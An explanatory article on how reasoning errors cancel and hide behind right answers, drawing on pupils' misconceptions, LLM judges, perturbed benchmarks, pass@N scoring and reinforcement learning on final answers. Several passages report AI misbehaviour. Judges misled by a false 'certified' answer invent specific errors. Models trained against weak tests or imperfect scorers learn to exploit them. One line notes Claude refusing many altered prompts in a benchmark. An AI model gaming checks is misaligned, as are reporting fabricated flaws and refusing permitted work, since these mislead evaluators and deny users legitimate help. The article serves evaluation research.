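ARES should also catch the misaddition in 47 + 38 if the solver writes "4 + 3 = 8". But if the solver writes only that the tens digit is 8, ARES should accept the claim, because it follows from the question and ARES doesn't test whether the solver used that support to reach it.

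### Rubrics and shortcuts

A rubric lists what the judge should look for in a particular problem. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) generated rubrics for 16,000 problems, mainly for training. They had GPT-5 solve each problem several times, sorted the solutions by whether the final answer was right, and had the model list what distinguished the two groups. The rubric items describe good steps, known mistakes, and optional extras that earn credit, such as cross-checking. A judge then decides which items apply and links each one to a step.

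A rubric built from sampled solutions gives the judge specific errors to look for. But sorting those solutions by final answer puts any with offsetting errors among the successes, where their false steps can shape the rubric's description of good work. The rubric can also miss a mistake that none of the sampled solutions contained.

A perfect step checker would still pass a shortcut that contains no false statement, such as a guessed answer that happens to fit. Ren and colleagues used a panel of AI judges to find such shortcuts. The judges receive the problem and the solution but not the reference answer, and no model judges its own solutions.

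The panel's overall recall was 61%, but it varied widely by subject. The panel found 76% of the shortcuts that experts had confirmed in mathematics, 58% in physics and 44% in chemistry. In chemistry, the panel and the experts flagged similar shares of solutions (30.9% and 33.0%), but with a recall of 44%, slightly more than half of the panel's flags must have been on solutions that the experts considered clean. The experts' reliability is unknown because only one expert labelled each solution.

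### Giving the checker the right answer

Evaluators usually have the reference answer, and Yeadon and colleagues tested whether giving it to a model helps the model check the reasoning. Of their 237 physics solutions, 130 had no errors, 83 had wrong answers, and 24 had right answers but contained a false step. Eight models, from the fairly weak Qwen3-32B to Claude Fable 5, judged the same solutions under several conditions. In one, they did not get the reference answer. In another, they got it as an unverified suggestion. In a third, the prompt presented it as known to be correct and warned that a right answer can follow a false step.

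The researchers measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of flawed solutions a model flags and the share of clean ones it passes. Guessing gives 0.5. The eight models' mean rose from 0.637 without the answer to 0.712 with the unverified answer and 0.796 with the certified one. The models improved less at naming the exact step that was wrong, from 26% of flawed solutions to 38%.

Almost all the improvement in catching errors came from solutions with wrong answers, where the share that the models flagged rose by 29.9 percentage points. For the 24 solutions with right answers and a false step, the share fell by 8.3 points, from about 52% to 44% (95% interval: −19.6 to +3.0 points). Because the interval includes zero, the experiment does not establish that the answer made the models worse, but a gain near 29.9 points is implausible. Among solutions with right answers, the models'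 balanced accuracy hardly changed, from 58.6% to 59.7%.

The overall score can be misleading. A program that flags a solution whenever its final answer differs from the reference would catch 83 of the 107 flawed solutions and pass all 130 clean ones, for a balanced accuracy of (0.776 + 1)/2 = 0.888. That is higher than the models' average, although the program ignores the reasoning and misses all 24 flawed solutions with correct answers. Access to the reference answer also made very different models look alike. Without it, Qwen3-32B had a balanced accuracy of 0.528 and Fable 5 had 0.844. With it, they flagged 96% and 99% of the solutions with wrong answers.

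The researchers then changed only the answer they gave seven of the models as correct. For 82 solutions with wrong answers, they told the models that the solution's own answer was correct. The share of solutions the models flagged was 0.659 lower than when they had the true answer, and 0.389 lower than when they had no answer.

A matching false answer even led models to pass solutions in which they had already found an error. In 177 cases, a model had named the exact first error when it judged without an answer. Models passed only two of these solutions when given the true answer, but 98 when given the matching false one. Stronger models were also affected. Fable 5 flagged 83% of these flawed solutions without an answer and 19% with the false one.

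The opposite swap led the model to report errors that did not exist. For 50 error-free solutions, the prompt labeled as correct a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. The share of solutions flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the model placed the error in the middle of the solution rather than in the conclusion. Someone reading only these verdicts would think the model had found a specific flaw in the derivation.

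Yeadon and colleagues point out that a judge can rationally rely on a certified answer, because if the certificate is reliable, a matching answer is evidence that the solution is sound. But the resulting score then measures how well the judge checks answers as well as how well it checks reasoning, and benchmark answers are not always reliable. The researchers closely reviewed 99 physics questions and judged the reference answer wrong or physically defective in 16 of them. They recommend testing judges without the answer and reporting results separately for flawed solutions with right answers.

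The result for those solutions rests on only 24 cases. Two of the solutions had arguments that failed, and the models flagged these in 88% of verdicts without the answer and 56% with it. Two solutions are too few to support a general conclusion, but they are the cases an evaluator would most want a judge to catch. The swapped-answer test is stronger evidence, because it compares verdicts on identical reasoning and the effect went in the same direction in all seven models.

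### Proof assistants

A *proof assistant* such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules from the axioms, the stated assumptions or earlier results. Lean would reject the step 4 + 3 = 8 even if it cancelled an earlier mistake and led to the right answer, so a finished proof cannot contain offsetting errors. The evaluator still has to check that the proof is finished, because Lean lets users mark gaps with a placeholder and issues only a warning.

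A proof checker such as Lean guarantees that the formal proof is valid, but not that the working it was translated from is valid. Lean can confirm by direct calculation that 47 + 38 = 85 without checking how the solver reached 85. A person or model translating a flawed solution may also correct its errors. To test whether a model can reason correctly, an evaluator needs either a formal proof written by the model itself or a translation that preserves every step.

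The formal statement must also match the question, and a proof assistant cannot check that. Suppose a question asks how many whole numbers *n* satisfy *n* − 5 = 0. The answer is one. But in Lean, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. If someone writes the question using natural numbers, every number from 0 to 5 satisfies the equation, and Lean will accept a proof that there are six solutions. Contradictory assumptions in the formal statement are worse, because they make any conclusion provable.

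A formal statement can also be true but too weak. In the earlier question about how many pairs of positive numbers satisfy an equation, Claude found one pair by trial but did not rule out others. If the statement is only that a solution exists, that pair proves it, and the missing half of the argument goes unnoticed. The statement has to be that exactly one pair exists.

Someone therefore has to compare the formal statement with the original question, and they can make the same kinds of mistakes as in any other judgement. This is usually much less work than checking the whole derivation, because a long proof may establish a statement of only a few lines. In physics and chemistry, more of the difficulty lies outside the proof. Lean can check the algebra that follows from a model of a violin, but not whether adding a mute lowers a real violin's resonance frequency.

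## Changing the question so that errors stop cancelling

Besides checking the working on one question, an examiner can ask a different one, because a wrong method that gets one question right usually gets some similar question wrong. The most useful questions are ones where the right method and each known wrong method give different answers.

Suppose a pupil subtracts correctly, takes the smaller digit from the larger in every column, or subtracts correctly except for treating 0 − *N* as *N*. The table gives the answer each method produces.

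| Problem | Correct method | Smaller digit from larger | Correct except that 0 − *N* = *N* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 − 23 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| 52 − 28 | 24 | 36 | 24 |
| 50 − 28 | 22 | 38 | 38 |
| 350 − 182 | 168 | 232 | 172 |

The problem 58 − 23 doesn't help the examiner, because every method gives 35. With 52 − 28, the examiner can catch a pupil who always takes the smaller digit from the larger, but not one who only has trouble with zeros. Both faults give 38 for 50 − 28, so the examiner can tell that something is wrong but not which fault caused it. Of these four problems, only 350 − 182 gives different answers for the correct method and each of the two faulty ones.

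An examiner can also combine problems. A pupil who answers 24 to 52 − 28 and 38 to 50 − 28 must have the trouble with zeros, because no other method in the table gives that pair of answers. The examiner still needs several problems of each kind, since any pupil can slip once.

### Siegler's balance scale

The psychologist Robert Siegler designed a test on this principle in the 1970s. Children see a beam with weights on pegs at various distances from the centre, and predict whether it will tip left, tip right or balance. The right method is to multiply weight by distance on each side and compare the products.

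Siegler described three simpler rules that children might follow. They might look only at the weights, use distance only when the weights are equal, or consider both but guess when one side has more weight and the other more distance. Later researchers proposed another rule, in which the child adds weight and distance instead of multiplying them. In the table, "3 at 2" means three weights at distance 2. The percentages are the expected shares of right answers from *The Balance-Scale Task Revisited* (Hofman, Visser and colleagues, 2015).

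| Left and right | What happens | Weight only | Distance if weights are equal | Guess in conflicts | Add | Multiply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 at 2, 2 at 2 | Left goes down | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 at 1, 2 at 3 | Right goes down | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 at 2, 1 at 4 | Left goes down | 100% | 100% | 33% | 0% | 100% |
| 4 at 1, 2 at 3 | Right goes down | 0% | 0% | 33% | 0% | 100% |
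| 2 at 3, 3 at 2 | Balance | 0% | 0% | 33% | 100% | 100% |

The pattern of right and wrong answers matters more than the total. Siegler used six types of problem, and in three of them weight and distance conflict. On a test with equal numbers of each type, a child who considers distance only when the weights are equal would get two-thirds of the answers right. A child who guesses in conflicts would get the same score on average. But the first child would get every conflict problem right in which the heavier side goes down, while the second would average only a third of them.

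A child can do worse on some problems after learning something. Schmidt and Ling (1996), in *A Decision-Tree Model of Balance Scale Development*, describe this pattern in problems like three weights at distance 2 against one weight at distance 4. Children who look mainly at weight get these problems right. They often get them wrong once they start to take distance seriously, then get them right again when they learn to multiply weight by distance.

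Filion and Sirois (2021), in *Children's (Mis)understanding of the Balance Beam (Online Edition)*, gave forty children sixteen balance problems and matched each child to the rule that best fitted their answers. Of the twenty children aged four or five, twelve best matched random guessing and six the weight-only rule. Of the twenty aged nine or ten, nine matched the rule of using distance to break ties, which was the most common match in that group. Three of the older children matched the multiplication rule, but Filion and Sirois suspect these three may have succeeded by intuition, because children do not usually understand that rule before about fourteen.

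Matching answers to a list of rules has two weaknesses. First, a child may follow a rule that isn't on the list. If all the conflict problems were like "2 at 3, 3 at 2", a child who added would look like an expert. Second, problems of the same type are not always interchangeable. Schmidt and Ling report that children do better when the two products are far apart, so an examiner who chooses such problems may credit them with a more advanced rule. Hofman and colleagues found that distinct rules best explained the answers of 779 children on a paper test. To explain the answers of 808 children who played an online game with feedback and a time limit, they also had to take account of the difference between the products.

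### Comparing decimals

Some children think that a decimal with more digits is always larger. Such a child correctly picks 4.63 over 4.5, but also picks 4.45 over 4.5. Other children think that shorter decimals are larger, and make the opposite mistakes. The University of Melbourne's *Summary of Misconceptions about Decimal Numbers* points out that if a class mainly discusses decimals of equal length, the belief that longer decimals are larger goes unchallenged.

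Researchers there developed a test of thirty pairs in which pupils circle the larger number. In five of the pairs the shorter decimal is larger, as in 4.8 and 4.63, and in another five the longer decimal is larger, as in 5.736 and 5.62. Steinle and Stacey, in *A Longitudinal Study of Students' Understanding of Decimal Notation*, analysed 3,531 completed tests. In 72% of them, the pupil got all ten of these pairs right, or got one set of five entirely right and the other entirely wrong. A pupil who chose at random would produce one of the two split patterns once in 512 tests on average. The total score would not distinguish a split pattern from guessing, because five out of ten is also what a guessing pupil would be expected to get.

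Changing a single word can also separate these ideas. *Travelling the Road to Expertise* (Stacey, 2005) describes a British survey that gave fifteen-year-olds the numbers 0.625, 0.5, 0.375, 0.25 and 0.125. When asked for the largest, 61% were right, but when asked for the smallest, only 37% were. A pupil who thinks longer decimals are larger can correctly choose 0.625 as the largest, but then chooses 0.5 as the smallest, as 22% did. Another 34% chose 0.625 as the smallest, which fits pupils who compare decimals as if 0.625 meant 1/625.

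The same pupils think that 0.3 is larger than 0.4, because 1/3 is larger than 1/4. Earlier researchers had left such pairs out of their tests, presumably because they seemed too easy, yet Stacey found this pattern in over 10% of eighth-graders. The thirty-pair test had a similar gap. More than 500 trainee teachers took another version that included comparing 0.6 with 0, and 13% chose 0 as the larger. Many of them made mistakes only on the three questions involving zero, so the original test would have classified them as experts.

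These beliefs can last for years. The University of Melbourne's *Using Decimal Comparison Tests* describes an experiment in which only six of fifty pupils changed category within a year. Stacey suggests that many misconceptions persist because pupils get a fair number of answers right and blame the wrong ones on carelessness.

### New numbers for language models

Researchers who test language models rarely know the possible wrong methods in advance. They usually change the numbers in a problem and check whether the model still solves it. If a faulty method gives the right answer for a share *p* of the possible numbers, it answers all *k* random variants correctly with probability *p*ᵏ. With five variants, a method that works half the time has a 3% chance of passing, and one that works nine times in ten has a 59% chance.

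At first, researchers wrote the templates by hand. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *ReasonAgain*, automated the work for GSM8K, the set of school word problems, and MATH, the set of competition problems:

1. GPT-4o identifies the numbers in a problem and writes a Python program that takes them as inputs and calculates the answer.
2. The researchers keep the program only if it gives the reference answer for the original numbers.
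3. GPT-4o proposes five new sets of numbers and rewrites the question for each.
4. The program calculates the new reference answers.

The check in step 2 is itself outcome grading, so a program with faulty reasoning can pass if it gives the right answer for the original numbers. Experts inspected 100 cases from each benchmark and found errors in 8 from GSM8K and 17 from MATH. Some errors came from programs that did not capture the right reasoning, and others from unsuitable new numbers, such as a negative value for a quantity that must be positive. Yu and colleagues also rounded both answers before comparing them, so a model could get credit for a slightly wrong answer.

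A more recent method avoids large numbers so that the new problems are not much harder to calculate. Barker, Lakha and colleagues used this method to test DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026). The models' accuracy fell by 12 to 26 percentage points on GSM8K, but mostly stayed near or above 98% on two sets of shorter, more regular problems.

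Many other robustness tests change only the wording or layout of a problem. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applies thirteen such changes to contest problems. It found the leading models largely resilient, apart from Claude, which refused many of the altered prompts. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average. These tests are a poor way to find offsetting errors, because if the numbers stay the same, a method whose mistakes cancel on the original problem also gets the reworded one right.

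### Problems that break the old method

A researcher can also change a problem so that the familiar method no longer works. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, took 279 of the hardest MATH problems and wrote two versions of each, a simple one that the original method still solves and a hard one in which a small edit makes that method fail. Both versions have a different answer from the original, so a model can't be marked correct for repeating the old answer.

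In one of the problems, ten people sit around a table and three of them, chosen at random, give a presentation. The original question asks for the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the hard version, they present in a specific order, and the first and third presenters must both sit next to the second. The three must still be in consecutive seats, but the second presenter must also be in the middle, which happens in a third of those cases, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the hard version wrong in half of 20 attempts, and in 30% of those failures it treated the new condition as the old one. As with a good decimal pair, the old method leads to a particular wrong answer, in this case 1/12.

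In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) made similar changes to 25 well-known puzzles, producing 149 variants that look like the originals but have different answers and are often easier. The models they tested, released between October 2024 and May 2025, solved almost all the originals. On the variants, o3 did best with 59.7%, and GPT-4o scored 29.5%.

The table compares the main results for models that the researchers tested on both versions.

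| Study | What changed | Model | Original | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Numbers in GSM8K | GPT-4o | 93.7% | 75.7% |
| Yu and colleagues | Numbers in MATH | GPT-4o | 84.3% | 50.8% |
| Huang and colleagues | Details, same method | o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% |
| Huang and colleagues | Details, old method fails | o1-mini | 94.3% | 78.5% |
| Mukhopadhyay and colleagues | Puzzle conditions and answer | o3 | Near 100% | 59.7% |

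Newer models have replaced all of these, so the scores are weak evidence about current models, but they are still useful for working out what causes a drop.

### What a drop in the score shows

If the score drops when the numbers change, the original score overstated how well the model handles similar problems, but the drop does not show that the model's errors had cancelled. The model may have memorised the original answer, or the new numbers may be harder to calculate with. A faulty method that worked only on the original numbers would also lower the score.

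Memorisation is the easiest of these to isolate, because researchers can compare problems that were probably in the training data with problems that probably were not. Huang and colleagues did this using MATH's public training set and its test set. The score of MetaMath-13B, a small mathematics model, fell from 32.3% to 7.3% on the simple versions of training problems, but rose from 5.2% to 7.8% on those of test problems. If the changes had only made the arithmetic harder, both scores should have fallen.

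Huang and colleagues asked their annotators to write hard versions that required more difficult problem-solving. They examined 20 of o1-mini's errors on problems where the model had solved an easier version, and attributed only about 40% to memorised methods or answers. The puzzles in *PHANTOM RECALL* are better evidence of memorisation, since an easier variant should not lower the score of a model that reasons from the stated conditions.

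Selecting problems by the model's first answer can by itself make the score drop on the variants. Barker and colleagues made variants only of problems that a model had already solved. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving any problem, whatever numbers it contains. Its score on the selected originals is 100%, because only solved problems were selected, but its expected score on the variants is 90%. Testing the model again on the same originals would show how much of the drop comes from selection.

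In *ReasonAgain*, GPT-4o got 79.5% of the variants right for GSM8K problems it had originally solved. If its failures had been spread randomly across the variants, it would have solved all five variants of about 32% of these problems, but it did so for 58.8%. Its failures were therefore concentrated in certain problems. A faulty method would produce this pattern, but so would a faulty reference program or a harder problem.

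Researchers can learn more from the wrong answers than from the score. If a model gives the original answer to a changed problem, it probably recalled that answer. If a calculation error disappears when the model has a calculator, the arithmetic was too hard. To show that two errors had cancelled, researchers need to predict the exact wrong answers. The solver who forgets to carry and takes 4 + 3 to be 8 should answer 89 for 47 + 32 and 53 for 25 + 38. A solver who gives both answers almost certainly has both faults, whereas a score of zero out of two could have many causes.

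### Asking for more than the final answer

An examiner can ask for a value from the middle of the calculation instead of changing the numbers. This exposes absorbed errors with little extra work, because a program can grade the extra value just as it grades the final answer. A question that asks for |*x*| would also ask for *x*, and one that asks for the numerator plus the denominator would also ask for the fraction. A solver who got 9/20 instead of 7/22 would then be marked wrong, even though both fractions give a sum of 29. The model that counted the physical values below 14 correctly for a wrong reason would have had to list them, and its rule would have made it list the same value twice instead of 11.79 and 11.85.

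Thresholds and rounding hide the most errors, so it is especially useful to ask for the value before either is applied. In the earlier model of a ten-step calculation, a quarter of the right answers to a threshold question had an error in the working, but almost none did when the answer could be any of a thousand equally likely values.

To expose offsetting errors, the examiner has to ask for a value that the first mistake has changed and the second has not yet corrected. For 47 + 38, this value could be the digit carried into the tens column. Asking for the tens digit of the answer would not help, because the solver already has it right.

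The extra value must also be one that every valid method produces. A solver who works out 47 + 38 as 50 + 35 never carries a digit, and should not lose marks for that. Asking for a particular value may tell the solver which method to use, so the examiner learns less about whether the solver would have found that method alone.

Filion and Sirois asked children what each side of a balance would do, instead of which way it would tip. Nine of the twenty younger children gave impossible answers, usually that both sides would go down. The usual question offers only possible outcomes, so these children would have had to pick one and could have been right by luck. Filion and Sirois acknowledge, though, that splitting the question in two may have led children to think of the sides as moving separately. The beam could also ring a bell, and children predicted more impossible downward movements when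 the bell hung below the beam than when it hung above.

### Errors that cancel in every variant

Changing the numbers doesn't reveal a wrong method if the method gives the right answer for all of them. Suppose every balance problem has *a* weights at distance *b* on one side and *b* weights at distance *a* on the other. A child who multiplies gets *ab* on both sides, and a child who adds gets *a* + *b* on both sides. Both correctly predict that the beam will balance, however many of these problems they see.

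The same can happen with a template for 47 + 38. If it changes only the units digits and always picks two that add up to ten or more, the solver who forgets the carry and thinks 4 + 3 is 8 gets every variant right. For 46 + 39, for example, the solver writes 5 in the units column and 8 in the tens column, which gives the correct answer, 85. A thousand such variants would be no better than one at exposing the errors, although a perfect score on them would look like strong evidence of a sound method. A wrong conversion factor likewise cancels out of every ratio of two lengths.

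An examiner can expose these faults only with a question in which the errors don't cancel. Two weights at distance 2 balance four weights at distance 1, but a child who adds weight and distance instead of multiplying them compares 4 with 5 and predicts that the side with four weights will go down. The sum 47 + 32 needs no carry, so no carrying error can offset the misaddition. A question that asks for a single length exposes a wrong conversion factor, because the answer depends on it.

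## Hard problems, repeated attempts and training on right answers

A model that rarely solves a problem properly can still get it right by luck, so faulty work makes up more of the right answers on hard problems. Suppose a model solves a problem validly with probability *p* and reaches the right answer by faulty work with probability *q*. The faulty share of its right answers is then

*q*/(*p* + *q*).

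When *q* is 1%, fewer than 2% of the right answers are faulty if *p* is 60%, but 91% are faulty if *p* is only 0.1%. The model is lucky equally often in both cases, and only its ability to solve the problem differs.

### Harder problems

This formula closely fits the olympiad solutions that Guo and colleagues had mathematics graduate students grade. Two reasoning models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, wrote the solutions. The table covers the 146 problems with a definite answer.

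| Source of the problems | Right and sound (*p*) | Right but unsound (*q*) | Unsound share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online collection of school olympiad problems | 54% | 39% | 42% |
| Chinese olympiad, preliminary round | 47% | 41% | 46% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 0% | 42% | 100% |

The chance of an unsound right answer is about 40% in every row. The unsound share rises because sound solutions become rarer, and the international problems had no sound solutions. That row has only 13 right answers. The graders also counted a guess without a proof as unsound, which is a severe standard for problems whose answers are easier to guess than to prove. If the answers to hard problems are also hard to guess, *q* will fall too, and the unsound share will grow only if *p* falls faster.

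Wang and colleagues found a similar rise in older models. They tested three general Llama models and three Qwen models specialised in mathematics on 100 competition problems from MATH, 90 from AIME and 100 from the olympiad set Omni-MATH. Annotators checked each step of the solutions for skipped reasoning, logical errors, miscalculations and misunderstood concepts. They could ignore minor errors and accepted self-corrections, so the rates leave out many harmless slips.

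For the largest Qwen model, the share of right answers reached through faulty solutions was lowest on MATH and highest on Omni-MATH. Faulty solutions were longer on average than solutions with right answers overall, but length does not explain the rise in their share, because the faulty solutions to Omni-MATH were shorter than those to AIME.

Larger models did not always reason more soundly either. On AIME, the smallest Qwen model had a lower faulty share than a Llama model with almost fifty times as many parameters. The Llama model skipped steps and made logical errors more often. One solution that Wang and colleagues print has seven headings for calculations but no calculations, followed by the right answer, 245. In another solution, the model calculated a sum as 3.32 instead of about 3.85, but the problem needed only the whole-number part, so the answer was still 3.

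All six models are now obsolete, but Yeadon and colleagues collected physics solutions in which models from 2026 still reach right answers with false steps in the working.

### Many attempts at one problem

Researchers often let a model try a problem *N* times and count it as solved if any attempt is right. They call this measure pass@*N*, and use it to estimate what the model could achieve if something picked out its best attempt. If the attempts are independent, the measured success rate is

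1 − (1 − *p* − *q*)ᴺ,

while the chance of at least one valid solution is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

With *p* = 0.001, *q* = 0.01 and 100 attempts, the measured rate is about 67%, but the chance of a valid solution is only about 10%. The gap between the two is widest at around 240 attempts, where they are 93% and 21%. Unless *p* is zero, the gap then closes slowly, because even a rare valid solution turns up eventually.

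This problem can look much smaller with one attempt per problem than with many. Suppose half of a benchmark consists of such hard problems, and the model solves the other half validly 50% of the time, with *q* again at 1%. With one attempt per problem, the measured score is 26% and the valid score is 25%. With 100 attempts, they are 83% and 55%. The model solves nearly all the easier problems within the first few attempts, so most of the later gains come from hard problems, where right answers usually come from faulty reasoning.

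Wang and colleagues observed this on AIME. They compared pass@*N* with a method in which a separate scoring model chooses one of the *N* solutions, and only that one counts. Pass@*N* gave many more right answers but also had a much higher faulty share. After annotators removed the faulty solutions, its lead was much smaller, so even a perfect selector would improve the model less than the automatic score suggests. They found faulty solutions at every number of attempts they tried, up to 256.

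Mang and colleagues found that a small model's verified score levelled off at around 64 attempts, while its unverified score kept rising. Under the formula, *p* was therefore close to zero on the remaining problems.

Even verified scores can be too high when a model gets many attempts, because one wrongly accepted solution is enough for a problem to count as solved. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Mang and colleagues used as the judge, accepted 9 (3%) of the 304 solutions that human graders considered flawed. If a model produces 30 flawed solutions with the right answer to a problem and the judge's mistakes are independent, there is a 59% chance that the judge will accept at least one.

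### Rewarding the reasoning

Training can also reinforce faulty solutions. In answer-only reinforcement learning, a model tries each training problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes solutions with right answers more likely. A faulty solution with the right answer gets the same reward as a valid one.

Mang and colleagues tested an alternative that rewards the reasoning:

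1. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a ten-point marking scheme for each problem. The scheme has to work for any valid method, and it awards points for things like checking the necessary conditions and linking each result to the conclusion.
2. Gemini marks sample solutions against the scheme.
3. A small model learns to reproduce Gemini's marks.
4. This scorer marks every solution during training, and its mark replaces the reward for a right answer.

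They trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on about 9,000 problems, one with each kind of reward. The table shows the results on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, with 1,024 attempts at each.

| | Rewarded for right answers | Rewarded for reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with a right answer | 57.9% | 83.9% |
| Problems with a right answer and valid reasoning | 26.7% | 62.6% |

More than half of the problems that the answer-trained model "solved" had no valid solution among the 1,024 attempts, compared with a quarter for the other model. Gemini's leniency as a judge probably doesn't explain the difference, because its mistakes favoured the answer-trained model. In the comparison with human graders, it wrongly accepted 8 of 152 flawed solutions from that model and only 1 of 153 from the other.

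Across the benchmarks, unexplained jumps to the right answer fell by 71%, from 175 to 50, and unchecked conditions fell from 232 to 113. But errors that did not affect the answer, the category that includes offsetting errors, rose from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute the rise to longer and more detailed solutions, which leave more room for small mistakes. The method mainly taught the model to stop jumping to answers without explanation, and there is no sign that it reduced offsetting errors.

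This method also costs more than comparing answers, because it requires paying for Gemini's marking schemes and marks, training the scorer and running it on every solution. Mang and colleagues estimate that having Gemini mark every step directly would take about 200 calls per problem, which they could not afford, so they could not test how much of the gain came from the marking schemes and how much from Gemini's own knowledge. They also dropped problems that Gemini got wrong, so the method can't easily go beyond what the stronger model can solve.

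The scorer also makes mistakes. Of the solutions it gave full marks, 17.6% were flawed. A model can learn to exploit such mistakes during training. In *Beyond Correctness*, a step scorer helped choose four of a model's solutions to each problem for training. As the pool grew from four solutions to sixteen, giving the scorer more influence, the model's accuracy rose and then fell. When the scorer could choose only among solutions with right answers, the decline came later.

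Still, rewarding individual steps can work well. Xie and colleagues trained a model this way. It got 46.7% of the answers right on AIME 2025, and an independent AI judge found no wrong step in any of those solutions.

### Can rewarding answers improve reasoning?

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that rewarding only the final answer also improves reasoning, because valid work reaches the right answer more reliably than faulty work. In the common training method they analyse, a solution's effect on training depends on how its reward compares with the average for all attempts at the same problem.

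Suppose 20% of a model's attempts are valid. Valid attempts reach the right answer 90% of the time, and faulty ones 30%. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.42. A valid attempt earns 0.48 more than that on average, and a faulty one earns 0.12 less. In general, if a share *v* of the attempts is valid, and valid and faulty attempts succeed with probabilities *a* and *b*, their average advantages are

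(1 − *v*)(*a* − *b*) and −*v*(*a* − *b*).

Whenever *a* is larger than *b*, training should make valid work more common. This is true in the example even though 57% of the right answers come from faulty work, because the many faulty attempts that fail count against faulty work as a whole.

The argument is about averages, but some faulty methods do much better than others. A shortcut that succeeds 60% of the time beats the average of 0.42, so training reinforces it. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training can strengthen a wrong habit that happens to give right answers. If every training sum resembled 47 + 38, the solver with the two cancelling faults would always earn the reward, and training would reinforce both faults.

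Their proof also assumes many attempts per problem. With *p* = 0.001 and *q* = 0.01, most batches of sixteen attempts contain no right answer. In about 90% of the batches that do contain one, every right answer comes from faulty work, so only faulty work is rewarded.

As *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) recounts, Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that an untrained model overtakes its trained version on pass@*N* once each has hundreds of attempts. They concluded that answer-only training adds no reasoning beyond what the original model could already produce. Wen and colleagues reply that many of the untrained model's late successes reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. They count an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are right.

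They compared the model Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained only on answers. On ordinary pass@*N*, the original model caught up with the trained one. On the stricter measure, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because that contest took place after the original model's training data ended, so it couldn't have memorised the answers.

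The advantage was less apparent on two easier benchmarks and absent on a set with many physics problems. Wen and colleagues used a model with only 8 billion parameters to judge the reasoning. It checked each solution several times, and the trained model still scored highly when every check had to pass, but the researchers verified only some of the judgements by hand.

In their own training run, the share of right answers that were reached through sound reasoning rose steadily. After 180 training steps, the model got most of the easier training questions right almost every time, but a substantial share of those solutions contained flawed reasoning.

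*FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found no such rise. When a smaller Qwen model was trained on answers alone, the share of its right answers that came from flawed reasoning stayed at about 30% while its accuracy improved. Valid solutions still became more common, but only because there were more right answers. The two studies used different models and different AI judges, so it isn't clear which pattern is typical.

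Ding and colleagues suggest that rewarding right answers reached through flawed reasoning helps at first, when the model can't yet produce valid solutions, but limits its progress later. Their method gives 1 point for a right answer with valid reasoning, 0 for a right answer with flawed reasoning and −1 for a wrong answer. If eight attempts include two valid, two flawed and four wrong solutions, the average score is −0.25. The flawed solutions score above that average, so training encourages them. If the model later produces five valid, two flawed and one wrong, the average is 0.5 and training discourages the flawed ones. This change happens once valid solutions outnumber wrong ones. Ding and colleagues report fewer flawed solutions and higher accuracy on AIME and on graduate-level science questions than with answer-only rewards.

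Other studies found that answer-only training could make reasoning worse:

- Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut a small model's reasoning short at successive points and measured how much its answer changed. Over 40 puzzle-like tasks, training made the answer less dependent on the written reasoning in 19. Dependence rose reliably only in tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.
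- *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) trained a model on questions that combine text and images. Accuracy rose from 51% to 54%, but the share of solutions whose reasoning did not match the answer rose from 6% to 19% during the later part of training.
- Wang and colleagues found a faulty share of 25.9% in a model trained only on answers and 16.0% in a comparable one. With 90 problems, these rates correspond to 7 of 27 right answers and 4 of 25, a difference that could easily be chance.

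The result from Yu and colleagues suggests why flawed steps can survive this training. If the answer doesn't depend on the written steps, a false step doesn't lower the reward, so the model has no incentive to write a true one. In many of the tasks where this happened, a model trained to answer without any reasoning improved about as much. But in competition mathematics, models usually need the working to reach the answer, so the argument from Wen and colleagues should apply best there.

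Rewarding faulty work can also damage performance on new problems. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) trained a model to write code and deliberately included problems with weak tests, which some incorrect programs could pass. Midway through training, the model's accuracy on separate test problems suddenly dropped. The researchers suspect that it had learned to ignore unusual inputs or to write programs that were too slow, because such programs could still pass the weak tests.

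## How faults in a program cancel or fail to reach its output

A faulty line of code makes a test fail only if the test runs the line, the line produces a wrong value, the wrong value changes the output, and the test checks the part of the output that changed.

Abou Assi and colleagues give the example of a function that should return the median of three numbers but in one case returns the second number instead of the first. For 3, 2 and 1, the faulty line never runs. For 3, 3 and 5, it runs, but the result is still correct because the first two numbers are equal. For 2, 1 and 3, the function returns 1 instead of 2. Even then, a larger program that only checks whether the median is above 10 would give the right answer, and a test that only checks whether the function crashes would pass.

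### Execution, infection and propagation

In 1992 the software-testing researcher Jeffrey Voas described the first three conditions as execution, infection and propagation. A test executes the fault, the fault infects the program's state (the values of its variables), and the infection propagates to the output. Voas's method estimates the probability of each for a given line of code. A tester counts how often inputs run the line, plants simulated faults there to see how often they change the state, and corrupts the state directly to see how often the output changes.

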